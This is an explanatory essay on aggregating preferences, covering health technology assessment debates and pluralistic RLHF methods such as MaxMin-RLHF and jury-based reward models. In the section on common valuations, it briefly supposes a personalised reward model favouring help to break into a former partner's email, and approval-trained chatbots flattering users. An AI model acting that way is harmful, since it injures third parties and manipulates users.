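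A more direct solution would be to have the language model turn the patient's statement into weights, let the patient correct them, and then use a formula like Q_w to calculate the recommendation. The patient could then see how close their weights are to the point where the recommendation would change. This would work only when researchers have good estimates of each treatment's benefits and harms, and converting the statement into weights would add errors.

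### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

Some patients are unconscious or have lost the ability to make decisions, so they cannot give their weights. Doctors and relatives then try to choose what the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgment. A patient preference predictor is a statistical model meant to help them do this. A population-based predictor uses the choices of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. In 2024, Earp and co-authors proposed a personalised predictor, which would use a language model trained on material from the individual patient, such as their writing.

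The population-based version needs no personal history, but it can only predict what people in a group tend to want, which may not be enough to affect the decision. Suppose an unconscious patient needs either drug A or drug B. Drug A scores 5.5 points higher than drug B if the patient belongs to the larger group, but 26 points lower if they belong to the smaller one. A doctor should therefore be at least 83 per cent sure that the patient belongs to the larger group before choosing drug A. If 75 per cent of people of the patient's age and sex preferred drug A, drug B would still be the better choice.

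The same example shows why accuracy is an incomplete test of a predictor. Always predicting drug A would be right for 60 per cent of patients, but always predicting drug B would give patients a higher average value. Researchers should therefore also measure how much patients lose when a prediction is wrong.

People's inconsistent answers limit how accurate any predictor can appear. In the German survey, 83 per cent of people made the same choice between death and the worst health state two weeks later, so a predictor that repeated each person's first answer would match 83 per cent of the second answers. If people's errors were independent, each answer matched the person's underlying preference about 91 per cent of the time, so even a predictor that always gave that preference would match only about 91 per cent of answers.

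A personalised predictor could in principle pick up individual convictions that demographic data miss, such as a religious objection to a treatment. But in the PRISM-X experiment, GPT-4o predicted individual people's choices poorly when it played their roles. Those choices were between chatbots rather than treatments, and a model trained on years of someone's writing might do better. Even so, people may rarely write about the treatments they would accept after a severe stroke, and the patient cannot correct a wrong prediction. An explicit record of the person's wishes, made while they can still answer questions, would be better evidence than either kind of predictor.

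## Combining individual valuations into one decision

A clinic that knows every patient's preference weight may still have to stock a single drug, and a language model needs a default answer for users who have given no information about their preferences. Training a reward model on pooled data combines people's preferences by the Borda rule, even if the developer didn't choose that rule. A developer who first trains a separate reward model for each person or group, then merges the scores, has to choose an aggregation rule.

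In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) argues for modeling each person's preferences before combining them, because people can then audit, debate and adjust the rule that combines them. A developer can also try several rules on the same individual models without collecting new data. However, individual models need more data from each person, and their errors carry over into the combined decision.

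Health economists have mostly avoided the choice. *Approaches to Aggregation and Decision Making* (Phelps, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2018) traces cost-effectiveness analysis to a theory of how one individual maximises utility, which does not account for how benefits are spread across people. The US Flood Control Act of 1936, for example, required a project's total benefits to exceed its costs, no matter who received them. Economists have long proposed giving different people different weights, but Phelps and colleagues say that hardly anyone has done so meaningfully.

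### Three rules and two drugs

| Rule | Drug A | Drug B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60% | 40% | A |
| Mean value | 53.5 | 60.6 | B |
| Value for the worst-off group | 40 | 57 | B |

The mean and the worst-off rule both pick drug B here. If the smaller group made up less than about 17 per cent of patients, the mean would pick drug A instead, because that group's total loss, at 26 points per patient, would be smaller than the others' total gain, at 5.5 points per patient. The worst-off rule ignores group size, so it would still pick drug B even if the smaller group were one patient in a thousand.

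If the clinic could also stock the third drug from earlier, it would win under all three rules, so the choice of rule matters most when no good compromise is available.

### Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the product of people's gains over a baseline, such as what each of them would have if nobody took a decision. It comes from John Nash's work on bargaining in the 1950s. In this small case, two people compare three options:

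| Option | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Mean | Smaller gain | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 18 |
| Z | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

Option X has the highest mean, Z is best for the worst-off person, and Y has the highest Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the product of people's gains, so it depends on proportional changes. Moving from X to Y reduces the first person's gain by 40 per cent but triples the second person's.

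The option Nash welfare picks also doesn't depend on the units. If the second person's gains were recorded in units a tenth of the size, as 10, 30 and 35, the mean would switch to Z and the worst-off rule to X. Every product would be ten times as large, so Nash welfare would still pick Y.

The result does depend on the baseline. Suppose that having no decision would leave the second person 3 points worse off than the table assumes. Their gains then become 4, 6 and 6.5, and X wins with a product of 40. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, mention a version that uses each person's worst option as the baseline, so nobody has to agree on a zero. For the options in the table, this version picks Y. But adding a fourth option worth 0 to the first person and −10 to the second would change its choice to X, even though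 neither person wants the new option.

When groups differ in size, Nash welfare raises each group's gain to the power of that group's share. With a baseline of 0, drug A scores 52.3 and drug B 60.4, so drug B also wins under Nash welfare.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The rules need different information:

| Rule | What it needs from each person |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A ranking of the options |
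| Mean | The size of each preference, in a unit that means the same for everyone |
| Worst-off | A level of welfare on a scale shared by everyone |
| Nash welfare | Gains over an agreed baseline, in any unit |

Separately trained reward models supply the rankings, but their scores have no common unit. Freedman notes that the size of a person's fitted weights partly reflects how consistently they choose. A rater who picks their preferred answer 95 per cent of the time gets a score gap of 2.9 between the two answers, while one who does so 73 per cent of the time gets a gap of 1. Averaging their scores gives the more consistent rater almost three times the influence, even if both care equally.

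A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits how rankings alone can be combined. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking always prevails. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, and the Borda rule fails because adding near-copies of one answer can change the order of two others.

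Arrow's theorem does not apply to rules that use how strongly each person prefers the options, provided those strengths can be compared between people. The mean of everyone's values, for example, always gives a consistent ranking and meets all three conditions. Amartya Sen later proved that the impossibility returns if each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Bradley-Terry scores from separate reward models are on scales like this. A developer can make them comparable by assuming that all raters are equally noisy, or by giving everyone's scores the same range, but either is a further value judgment or a guess. Nash welfare avoids the need for this by measuring each person's gain from a baseline, so its ranking of two options can also depend on that baseline.

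Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. If each user has an ideal answer length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length, majority voting between lengths doesn't produce cycles. So the theorem is no reason to think all rules are equally bad.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to language model training. The method requires a record of which rater made each choice, and it infers the groups from those choices. It starts with a fixed number of reward models, one per group, and assigns each rater to the model that makes their choices most probable. It then refits each model to its own raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected score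 and adjusts the policy to raise that score, with the usual penalty for drift.

A policy that varies its choices at random may do better by this rule than any fixed choice. With the two drugs, giving drug A to a random 29 per cent of patients would bring both groups to an average of 58.6, whereas the worse-off group gets 57 if everyone takes drug B. Few clinics would accept this, since some patients in the smaller group would get a drug worth 26 points less to them, but a chatbot could vary its answers at random without anyone noticing.

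In a small experiment, 80 per cent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary training on the pooled preferences produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences did not conflict.

The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter language model and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted one group's choices with 67 per cent accuracy and the other's with 70 per cent. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The clustering method sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. The next table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won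 against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 from each group's point of view.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, where its average lead is 1.4 to 4.8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so leads of this size could be due to chance.

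Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the smaller and more distinctive a group is, the worse training on one pooled reward serves it, which they call an impossibility result. But MaxMin-RLHF also produces one policy for everybody, and no single policy can be ideal for groups that want opposite things.

A more practical problem is that the method compares scores from separately fitted reward models. Adding 10 points to every score in one group's model would not change its predictions, but that group would probably never appear worst off, so training would ignore it. Comparing each group's gain over the starting model would remove this offset, though the groups' scores could still be in different units. *MPO* (2025) adds that competing objectives make this kind of training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute.

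### One formula from the mean to the minimum

Park and colleagues treat the rule as a setting that the developer can adjust. They first learn a reward model for each person, using shared features and personal weights. They then merge the scores r of all the people with the formula

merged score = (1/α) × log(average over people of e^(αr))

When α approaches 0, this becomes the mean. As α becomes more negative, the lowest score counts for more, until only the minimum matters. Applied to the case of two people and three options, the formula gives these scores:

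| α | Option X | Option Y | Option Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | X |
| −1 | 1.69 | 3.64 | 3.5 | Y |
| −2 | 1.35 | 3.35 | 3.5 | Z |

A positive α would favour the people who are already best off. The value of α has no fixed meaning unless the scores share a common unit, because doubling everyone's scores has the same effect on the choice as doubling α.

The paper proves that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, if people's weights vary enough. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

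The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. Park's team trained on 5,373 comparisons from each of the five workers who had judged the most pairs, whereas a typical PRISM user made about 20. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best personalised and clustered reward models predicted choices significantly better than a pooled one. The test of aggregation was much weaker. It merged scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence instead of scores from different people. The paper reports only sample outputs for five values of α, so it doesn't show which setting people would prefer.

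### A jury of reward models

Freedman's pipeline avoids comparing scores between people by having each person's reward model vote. It first learns shared features and each person's weights, as LoRe does. When a question arrives, a language model writes a varied set of answers, a jury of individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. From time to time, new participants answer a small set of questions. The system fits their weights, keeping the shared features fixed, and adds their reward models to the pool of jurors. This is meant to let it follow changes in society's values without retraining.

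The default rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Freedman chose it because adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the result. Like any rule based on rankings, it ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A jury that had the same mix of preferences as the patients in the two-drug example would choose drug A.

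Nobody has data on future values, so Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She invented their weights on six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity. Each person's model was fitted to 20 comparisons and ranked pairs of new answers correctly 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman used four voting rules and repeated each vote with 200 random juries.

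In seven of the nine cases where all jurors came from one century, the four rules usually elected the same answer. When jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, instant runoff and simple plurality most often chose the answer that 16th-century juries favoured. The Borda and Copeland rules most often chose the favourite of 20th-century juries, perhaps because that answer was an acceptable second choice for the other jurors.

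The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41 per cent of the mixed juries, so a public body that used one such jury could get a different answer by drawing another.

Freedman also bounds how far a jury's values can be from those of the current population. The distance is at most the sum of three errors: mistakes in fitting jurors' weights, the sampling error of a finite jury, and staleness, because some jurors joined earlier. If the jury covers the last ω periods and values move by at most δ per period, staleness is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. For five periods with a drift of 0.02 per period, that is 0.04. A longer window reduces sampling error by adding jurors, but the error falls slowly. With six features, halving it takes roughly 32 times as many jurors.

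The simulation used hand-made features known to capture every moral difference between the centuries. In a real system, the shared features may miss a concern that arises later, and new jurors could not vote on it. Freedman suggests that a varied jury would also be harder for a language model to exploit than a single reward model, but the experiments did not test this. Because the jurors share features, a flaw in one could mislead many jurors at once.

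### Choosing whom to ask

A welfare rule can also guide the collection of data. Ding and colleagues, whose method directs a limited number of human answers to the people whom AI guesses represent worst, add up everyone's data quality with the formula

total = sum over people of weight × (quality + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

When ρ = 1, the formula ranks plans by their weighted mean valuation. When ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power, and the formula becomes a version of Nash welfare. When ρ is very negative, the formula comes close to ranking plans by the worst-off person's valuation. The weights let a developer favour a chosen group, such as the students a company designs a tutoring product for.

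At ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the simulated people gave that group more than a third of the human answers. The group's data quality rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but quality fell for the worst-represented tenth and on average across the population. When no group was favoured, changing ρ from 1 to −5 raised quality for the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points.

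These choices made little difference after training. Across four combinations of settings on two datasets, the trained models' scores for predicting preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. Picking comparisons with the method instead of at random raised the scores by at least 0.37 points.

In a small test, 13 people ranked answers from four models by how well they suited a written profile. Models trained with this method had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on all the correct labels. The raters judged on behalf of invented people, so the test doesn't show that real users would be happier.

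Even with better data, the rule for combining individual valuations can override a minority. For example, a clinic could know the smaller group's weights perfectly and still give everyone drug A after a majority vote.

### Keeping valuations in proportion

A developer can keep the valuations separate in an ensemble, a set of reward models that represents each preference in proportion to its share of the population. For the two drugs, the ensemble could contain six models with a weight of 0.65 on relief and four with a weight of 0.2. In 2024, Sorensen and co-authors called the broader aim of matching the population's spread of views "distributional pluralism".

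No patient has a weight near the mean of 0.47, so the mean hides information that the ensemble preserves. The ensemble can show a split of six to four, and a developer could have the system ask the user a question whenever the models disagree. A developer could also use the ensemble to choose a list of answers in which about four in ten suit the smaller group.

If the system must give one answer, it can draw a model at random each time and follow it. Over ten separate decisions, the smaller group would then get its preferred outcome about four times, whereas under majority voting it never would. This is attractive for a series of shared decisions, such as which local projects to fund. It works badly for choosing treatments, because only 52 per cent of patients would get the drug that suits them, and the average value would be 56.3, compared with 60.6 if everyone got drug B.

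A small ensemble may also fail to match the population's proportions. If a developer drew 30 patients at random from the two-drug population, the smaller group would make up a majority of the ensemble about one time in ten. Drawing a fixed number from each group prevents this, but the developer must already know the groups.

### Exaggeration under the mean

All these methods assume that people report their preferences honestly. Park and colleagues point out that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. Suppose three raters score two answers from 0 to 10, and the answer with the higher mean wins:

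| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 6 | 4 |
| Second rater | 4 | 6 |
| Third rater | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.67 | 5 |
| First rater, exaggerating | 10 | 0 |
| Mean after exaggeration | 6 | 3.67 |

By exaggerating, the first rater gets an answer worth 6 to them instead of 4. The others lose 3 points between them.

If everyone exaggerates, the mean loses its main advantage, because the smaller group's stronger preference no longer counts. If all patients gave their preferred drug 100 and the other 0, the mean would be 60 for drug A and 40 for drug B, the same as in a majority vote.

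Other rules also let raters gain by misreporting their preferences. Park's team gives an example in which each rater divides 100 per cent between two answers, and the system takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100. One rater favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 33 per cent. If the lone rater claims 87 to 13 instead, it gets 60 per cent, the share that rater wanted. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can also sometimes gain by casting a dishonest ballot under any voting rule that doesn't use chance, can elect any of three or more options, and isn't a dictatorship.

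### Making honesty pay

Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss that their report causes to others. In the example with three raters, the other two value answer B at 11 in total and answer A at 8. If the first rater's scores change the result from B to A, that rater pays the difference of 3. A rater who exaggerates to get A therefore ends up with 6 − 3 = 3, which is less than the 4 they would get from B by reporting honestly, with no payment.

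In this version, raters report percentages, and a rater's loss is the distance between their true percentages and the merged ones. The paper proves that reporting honestly is then a rater's best choice, whatever the others report, and that the merged result minimises the total loss. Ordinary optimisation methods can calculate both the result and the payments, whereas the original mechanism can be very hard to compute.

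The payments are the main drawback. The proof assumes that a rater's loss can be traded one for one against money, which would favour richer raters in practice. An honest person whose strong need changes the result also has to pay, which would be hard to defend in a health service. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could build them into raters' pay. They did not test either proposal with people.

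The mechanism also fails when raters collude. Suppose two raters each prefer answer A by 2 points and the rest prefer answer B by 5 points in total, so B should win. If the two raters both claim to prefer A by 10 points, A wins. Neither pays anything, because A would still have won on the other's claim alone.

Some rules discourage lying without payments, but they have drawbacks. If a developer picks one person at random and follows their choice, nobody has a reason to lie about their favourite, but the result depends on chance. For a single quantity, such as the length of an answer, a developer can use the median. If three users want 100, 200 and 500 words, the mean is 267, and the third user can raise it to 433 by asking for 1,000. The median is 200, and the third user cannot raise it by asking for a different length. However, the median ignores how much each user cares.

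## When one valuation should apply to everyone

The main reason to apply one valuation to everyone is that a person's choice often affects other people, who may pay for it, need the same resources or suffer the consequences. Nobody has to combine people's valuations when each person can get a different option. For example, a clinic that stocks two drugs can give each patient the one that suits them, and a chatbot can write long answers for some users and short ones for others.

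### Choices that other people pay for

Suppose drug A costs a health service £2,000 more per patient than drug B, and one point on the patients' scale is worth 0.01 QALYs. If 100 patients choose freely, the 60 in the larger group take drug A and gain 5.5 points each, or 3.3 QALYs in total. Their choice costs the service an extra £120,000. At £30,000 per QALY, that money would produce 4 QALYs for other patients. The population therefore loses 0.7 QALYs overall, even though every patient in the clinic chose well by their own standards.

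The service could charge these patients the extra £2,000. This would make them consider the cost, but it would give richer patients more choice than poorer ones. Under a common valuation, the service instead works out whether drug A is worth the extra money to an average patient and uses that result for everyone.

Some choices harm people other than the person making them. A patient who takes an antibiotic for a minor infection helps bacteria develop resistance, which can harm strangers. A user may badly want help getting into a former partner's email account, and an accurate individual reward model would give a high score to an answer that helps. More data about the user would not solve this, because the model does not represent the former partner, who has the most to lose.

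Equal treatment is another argument for a common valuation. If a health service measured benefit by each patient's own values, patients who had adapted to pain would have a weaker claim to an operation than others with the same illness. A common value set gives them all equal claims, although some may need the operation much more than others.

A common valuation is also easier to check. Anyone can look up a health state in a published value set, recalculate a decision and object to it. If a chatbot uses a different reward model for each user, an outsider who finds a bad answer can't easily tell whether the answer came from a fault or from the user's own preferences. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing how it fits the models and what limits apply to all of them.

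Finally, people have a reason to exaggerate when their own answers determine what they get from a shared budget. Participants in a national valuation survey have much less reason to, because one person's answers barely change the result and few participants know which treatments they will need. AI systems add another risk, because they can change the preferences they learn from. For example, training that rewards a chatbot for each user's approval may favour answers that accustom the user to praise.

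### Choices whose consequences fall on the chooser

Most of these arguments no longer apply when the options cost the same and affect only the person choosing. If drugs A and B have the same price, giving drug A to a patient in the smaller group leaves that patient 26 points worse off and benefits nobody.

Two separate arguments support following the patient's own weights. One is that people are entitled to decide what happens to their bodies, even if a doctor could choose better for them. The other is that patients usually know best how much nausea or pain interferes with the things they care about. The second argument is weaker when patients lack information or give different answers two weeks later, as many did in the German survey. But the population's average may be an even worse guide. For example, a patient who wavers between weights of 0.6 and 0.7 on symptom relief should take drug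 A either way, but the population's mean weight of 0.47 would favor drug B.

Many decisions have both private and shared consequences, and an institution can handle the two separately. A health service could use a common valuation to decide which drugs to fund, then let each patient use their own weights to choose among the funded drugs. It would still need a common default for patients who state no preference.

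### The HEMA dispute

In February 2025, three HTA organisations set up the Health Economics Methods Advisory (HEMA) to assess new methods independently. They were NICE, Canada's Drug Agency and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US non-profit. HEMA's first project was about which benefits an economic evaluation should count.

In its working principles, HEMA (2025) generally took the value positions of HTA bodies as given, including which benefits matter, how to weight them and which costs to count. Its working group could explain the strengths and weaknesses of those positions, but not recommend what they should be. Its conclusions are therefore about which methods suit bodies that have already chosen to value health for a population, and can't establish that this choice was right.

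*HEMA opens consultation on framework for evaluating benefits in health technology assessment* (McCool, 2025) describes HEMA's October 2025 draft report, which tested proposed benefits against three principles. A benefit should fall within the responsibilities of the health technology assessment (HTA) body, its value should be consistent with the population's preferences, and the analysis should consider what patients elsewhere would lose. On the second principle, the draft called for "average preferences of the general population rather than preferences of specific individuals".

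The final report, published in March 2026, recommended that HTA bodies not routinely add a benefit until they have evidence for including it in opportunity costs, meaning the benefits that the same money would have produced elsewhere. *Access in all areas?* (Ramagopalan and Pannelay, 2026) describes this as a high bar for changing methods.

An example shows why HEMA wanted the same benefits counted for both a new treatment and the care it displaces. Suppose a drug for a severe illness costs £40,000 per QALY, and the health service's money would otherwise produce one QALY for every £30,000. The drug fails. If the HTA body then decides that health gains in severe illness should count 1.5 times as much, the drug's cost falls to £26,667 per adjusted QALY, which is below £30,000. But the threshold may also need to change, because the displaced care may help severely ill people too. If half of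 the displaced QALYs would have gone to them, £30,000 would have produced 1.25 adjusted QALYs elsewhere. The correct threshold is then £24,000, and the drug still fails. It passes only if less than a quarter of the displaced QALYs would have gone to severely ill patients.

However, health services rarely know exactly what a new drug displaces. Lotte Steuten, a member of the working group, published a letter of dissent with the final report. According to Ramagopalan and Pannelay, she argued that leaving a relevant benefit out of the formal analysis is not neutral and could lead to unfair decisions and poor use of resources. She also pointed out that the current method already relies on incomplete evidence about opportunity costs, and that a broader list of benefits could count against a treatment as well as for it.

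Her objection is strongest when the displaced benefit is uncertain but unlikely to be large. In that case, a body could publish results for several plausible values of the benefit instead of leaving it out. HEMA's rule protects better against companies that list every advantage of a new drug while nobody lists the advantages of the care it replaces.

### The case against HEMA's population average

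The most detailed reply to the draft came from ten economists writing in their own names, most of them at the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center. In *Response to the Draft Report of the Health Economics Methods Advisory (HEMA)*, Chen, Doctor and colleagues (2025) argue that individuals pay for health care through taxes, premiums and charges, so its value should depend on what they want rather than what HTA bodies want. They also warn that basing prices on HTA bodies' preferences would lead companies to develop drugs for those bodies rather than for patients.

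Part of the dispute is about economic theory. The draft mentioned that a social welfare function cannot be derived from individual preferences. Chen and colleagues take this as a reference to Arrow's theorem, and reply that it does not apply to QALYs, which require comparisons of welfare between people. They prefer John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which shows that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if each person and society as a whole maximise expected utility, and society never opposes a change that benefits everyone.

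Chen and colleagues are right about Arrow's theorem, but Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights or show how to measure two people's utilities in the same units. They suggest that utilities are comparable if full health has one fixed value for everyone and death has another. This produces a common scale, but it assumes that the difference between full health and death matters equally to everyone.

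Their clearest example is a disease for which a blue pill is better for two-thirds of patients and a red pill is better for the rest. A single ranking based on average preferences would harm the minority, which is a good reason to offer both pills if they cost about the same. But if the health system could buy only one pill, a weighted sum of individual utilities would harm the same minority if the majority's gain were large enough. Patients benefit from having a choice of pills, which a different way of averaging their preferences would not give them.

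### How GRACE treats risk

Chen and colleagues recommend generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness, or GRACE. Two of them, Darius Lakdawalla and Charles Phelps, developed the method, so they have a professional interest in its adoption.

Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is risk-neutral, so a 50 per cent chance of gaining 2 QALYs counts the same as a guaranteed gain of 1. Under GRACE, an improvement in quality of life can be worth more to someone in poor health than to someone who is nearly well. This also makes a guaranteed gain more attractive than a gamble with the same average gain.

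A square root gives a simple illustration, although it is not GRACE's own formula. Suppose the value of living at quality of life q is √q. Improving from 0.16 to 0.36 raises the value from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2. An equal improvement from 0.64 to 0.84 raises it from 0.8 to about 0.92, a gain of only 0.12. Now suppose a patient at 0.16 can either move to 0.49 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of full health and no change. The gamble has a higher average quality of life, 0.58, but both options have a value of 0.7, so the patient should consider them equally good.

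Some patients, by contrast, would give up a fairly safe gain for a small chance of living much longer. Economists call this the value of hope. The square root cannot represent it, but Chen and colleagues argue that GRACE can, because it also works with theories in which people overweight small chances. The HEMA draft objected that patients may want such gambles because they overestimate their chances. That would be a reason to inform them better, but the objection would not apply to patients who understand the odds and still prefer the gamble.

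Chen and colleagues cite a study that applied GRACE to 69 drugs that ICER had evaluated. The method justified higher prices for drugs for severe diseases and lower prices for drugs for mild ones, and total spending rose by only 2 per cent. GRACE therefore need not be expensive, at least for those drugs, but the study doesn't show that patients would agree with the new prices.

HEMA's final report concluded that GRACE was not ready for routine use. According to Ramagopalan and Pannelay, the working group found GRACE inconsistent about whose preferences to use, and wanted the main empirical studies extended and checked in other countries.

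GRACE is also less individual than the debate around it suggests. According to Chen and colleagues, an analyst can combine the data from an ordinary QALY analysis with existing estimates of people's attitudes to risk. Those estimates describe a population, so although GRACE adds risk attitudes to the common valuation, two patients with opposite attitudes would still get the same value for the same treatment.

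### Is it paternalistic to ignore attitudes to risk?

The philosopher Johanna Thoma reaches a similar conclusion to GRACE's supporters without relying on their theory. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (2025), she notes that health economists ask the public how good or bad health states are, then ignore how people feel about risk. She calls this "pure risk paternalism".

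In her example, treatment A gives every patient 2 QALYs for certain. Treatment B costs the same and gives a 50 per cent chance of 5 QALYs, and otherwise none. A risk-neutral analyst would recommend B, because its average is 2.5 QALYs, even if every patient preferred A. Patients would prefer A if, for example, they valued QALYs by their square roots, because B would then be worth as much to them as 1.25 QALYs for certain.

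The usual defence is that individual risks cancel out in a large population. With 10,000 patients, treatment A produces 20,000 QALYs and treatment B produces about 25,000, with almost no chance of falling below 20,000. The HEMA draft similarly argued that HTA bodies can be risk-neutral because one funding decision has little effect on the health of a whole population. Thoma replies that this only shows there is little risk to the total. About 5,000 patients would still get nothing from treatment B, and the years other patients gained would not compensate them.

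She also rejects the idea that caution is irrational. Someone who repeatedly turns down small favourable bets will almost certainly end up poorer than if they had accepted them, which gives them a reason to become less cautious. But few people face a life-changing operation often enough for their good and bad luck to balance out.

Her argument matters in practice because attitudes to risk can reverse a recommendation. She describes a 1997 study of whether to operate on an enlarged prostate in an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man. A risk-neutral analysis favoured immediate surgery, while one that assumed mild to moderate caution favoured waiting, because surgery had immediate risks.

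Thoma considers several solutions. Analysts could use the population's average attitude to risk, which would help a population of cautious people but still override those who are less cautious. They could instead test a range of reasonable attitudes. Where the result depends on the attitude, the health service could fund both treatments and let patients choose with their doctors. Analysts could also report the risks that individual patients face, which would require less new mathematics.

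Letting patients choose is the best response to Thoma's example, because the treatments cost the same and no other patient loses anything. If treatment A cost £20,000 more, giving it to patients who prefer its certainty would use money that could help others. An HTA body could then agree with Thoma about respecting attitudes to risk and still refuse to fund treatment A.

### Who pays and whose values count

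The two sides disagree about averaging, including whose preferences should go into the average and whether those preferences should include attitudes to risk. They also disagree about who loses when a health system spends more on a new treatment.

| Issue | HEMA | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences to average | The general population's | Individual patients' and consumers' |
| Risk to the individual patient | Not ready for routine inclusion | Should count |
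| What extra spending displaces | Other health care | Sometimes other goods |

The second disagreement is partly about facts. Health economists use two kinds of cost-effectiveness threshold, which *Cost effectiveness thresholds in policy and practice* calls demand-side and supply-side. A demand-side threshold is how much other spending people would give up for better health. A supply-side threshold is what it costs the existing health system to produce a little more health.

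Whether a health service should fund a drug can depend on where the money comes from, even when the valuation of health stays the same. Suppose people would pay £60,000 for a QALY, the service can produce one for £30,000, and a new drug costs £45,000 per QALY. If the budget is fixed, each QALY from the drug displaces 1.5 QALYs for other patients, so the service should refuse it. If the government raises taxes to pay for the drug, people give up £45,000 of other spending for each QALY, which they value at £60,000, so the service should accept it.

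Chen and colleagues argue that health budgets are not really fixed. They calculate that the budget of Britain's National Health Service grew by an average of 2.3 per cent a year after inflation from 1956 to 2022, to about 4.5 times its 1956 size. That is a good objection to the claim that new spending must always take money from other patients' care. But a budget can grow over decades and still be fixed in the year a hospital has to pay for a new drug.

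The National Pharmaceutical Council, a US research organisation funded by drug companies, also objects to the assumption of a fixed budget. Westrich, Wagner and Campbell (2026), in *The inaugural HEMA report*, argue that it suits NICE and Canada's Drug Agency better than the US, where public programmes, insurers and employers make separate decisions. They want HTA to inform those decisions instead of dictating them. Their point about the US is fair, but having many payers does not remove opportunity costs. An employer that spends more on drugs may pay lower wages or charge its staff higher premiums.

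The same mixture of issues appears in the programme for *Whose Preferences Should Govern Health Technology Adoption?*, a 2026 debate at ISPOR, the health economics society. Lakdawalla was to argue for including individuals' risk preferences. Andrew Briggs was to argue that decisions should rest on society's aggregate preferences, and to consider when exceptions might be justified. Melanie Whittington was to set out the strengths and weaknesses of both approaches.

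The programme links patients' and consumers' preferences with newer measures of value, and society's aggregate preferences with QALYs. These pairings aren't necessary. A public body could include everyone's average attitude to risk in a population value set, or it could let patients choose between equally expensive treatments while using ordinary QALYs to set the budget. The programme's own example, demand for anti-obesity drugs, is hard mainly because other people have to share the cost when millions of patients want a drug. Few people would object to a patient using their own values to decide whether the weight loss is worth the nausea.

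### US limits on QALYs

US law restricts QALYs mainly because of how they treat people with disabilities. Suppose a treatment extends two people's lives by ten years each. One is in full health and gains 10 QALYs. The other has a permanent disability, and their health state is rated 0.6 in the value set, so they gain only 6. If that person rated their own life at 0.95, they would gain 9.5. An HTA body can also avoid the problem by counting each added year of life equally for everyone.

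The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute and barred it from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended. The act also barred the health secretary from using such a threshold to determine coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices. In those negotiations, officials may not use comparative research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. A broader federal rule from 2024 bars organisations that receive federal health funding from denying or limiting care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

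Chen and colleagues state that the 2022 act prohibited American public payers from using QALYs in decisions, and that GRACE complies with the law. The first claim overstates the act, which restricts one way of using evidence in Medicare's price negotiations and does not ban QALYs by name. None of these laws stops a private organisation such as ICER from calculating QALYs.

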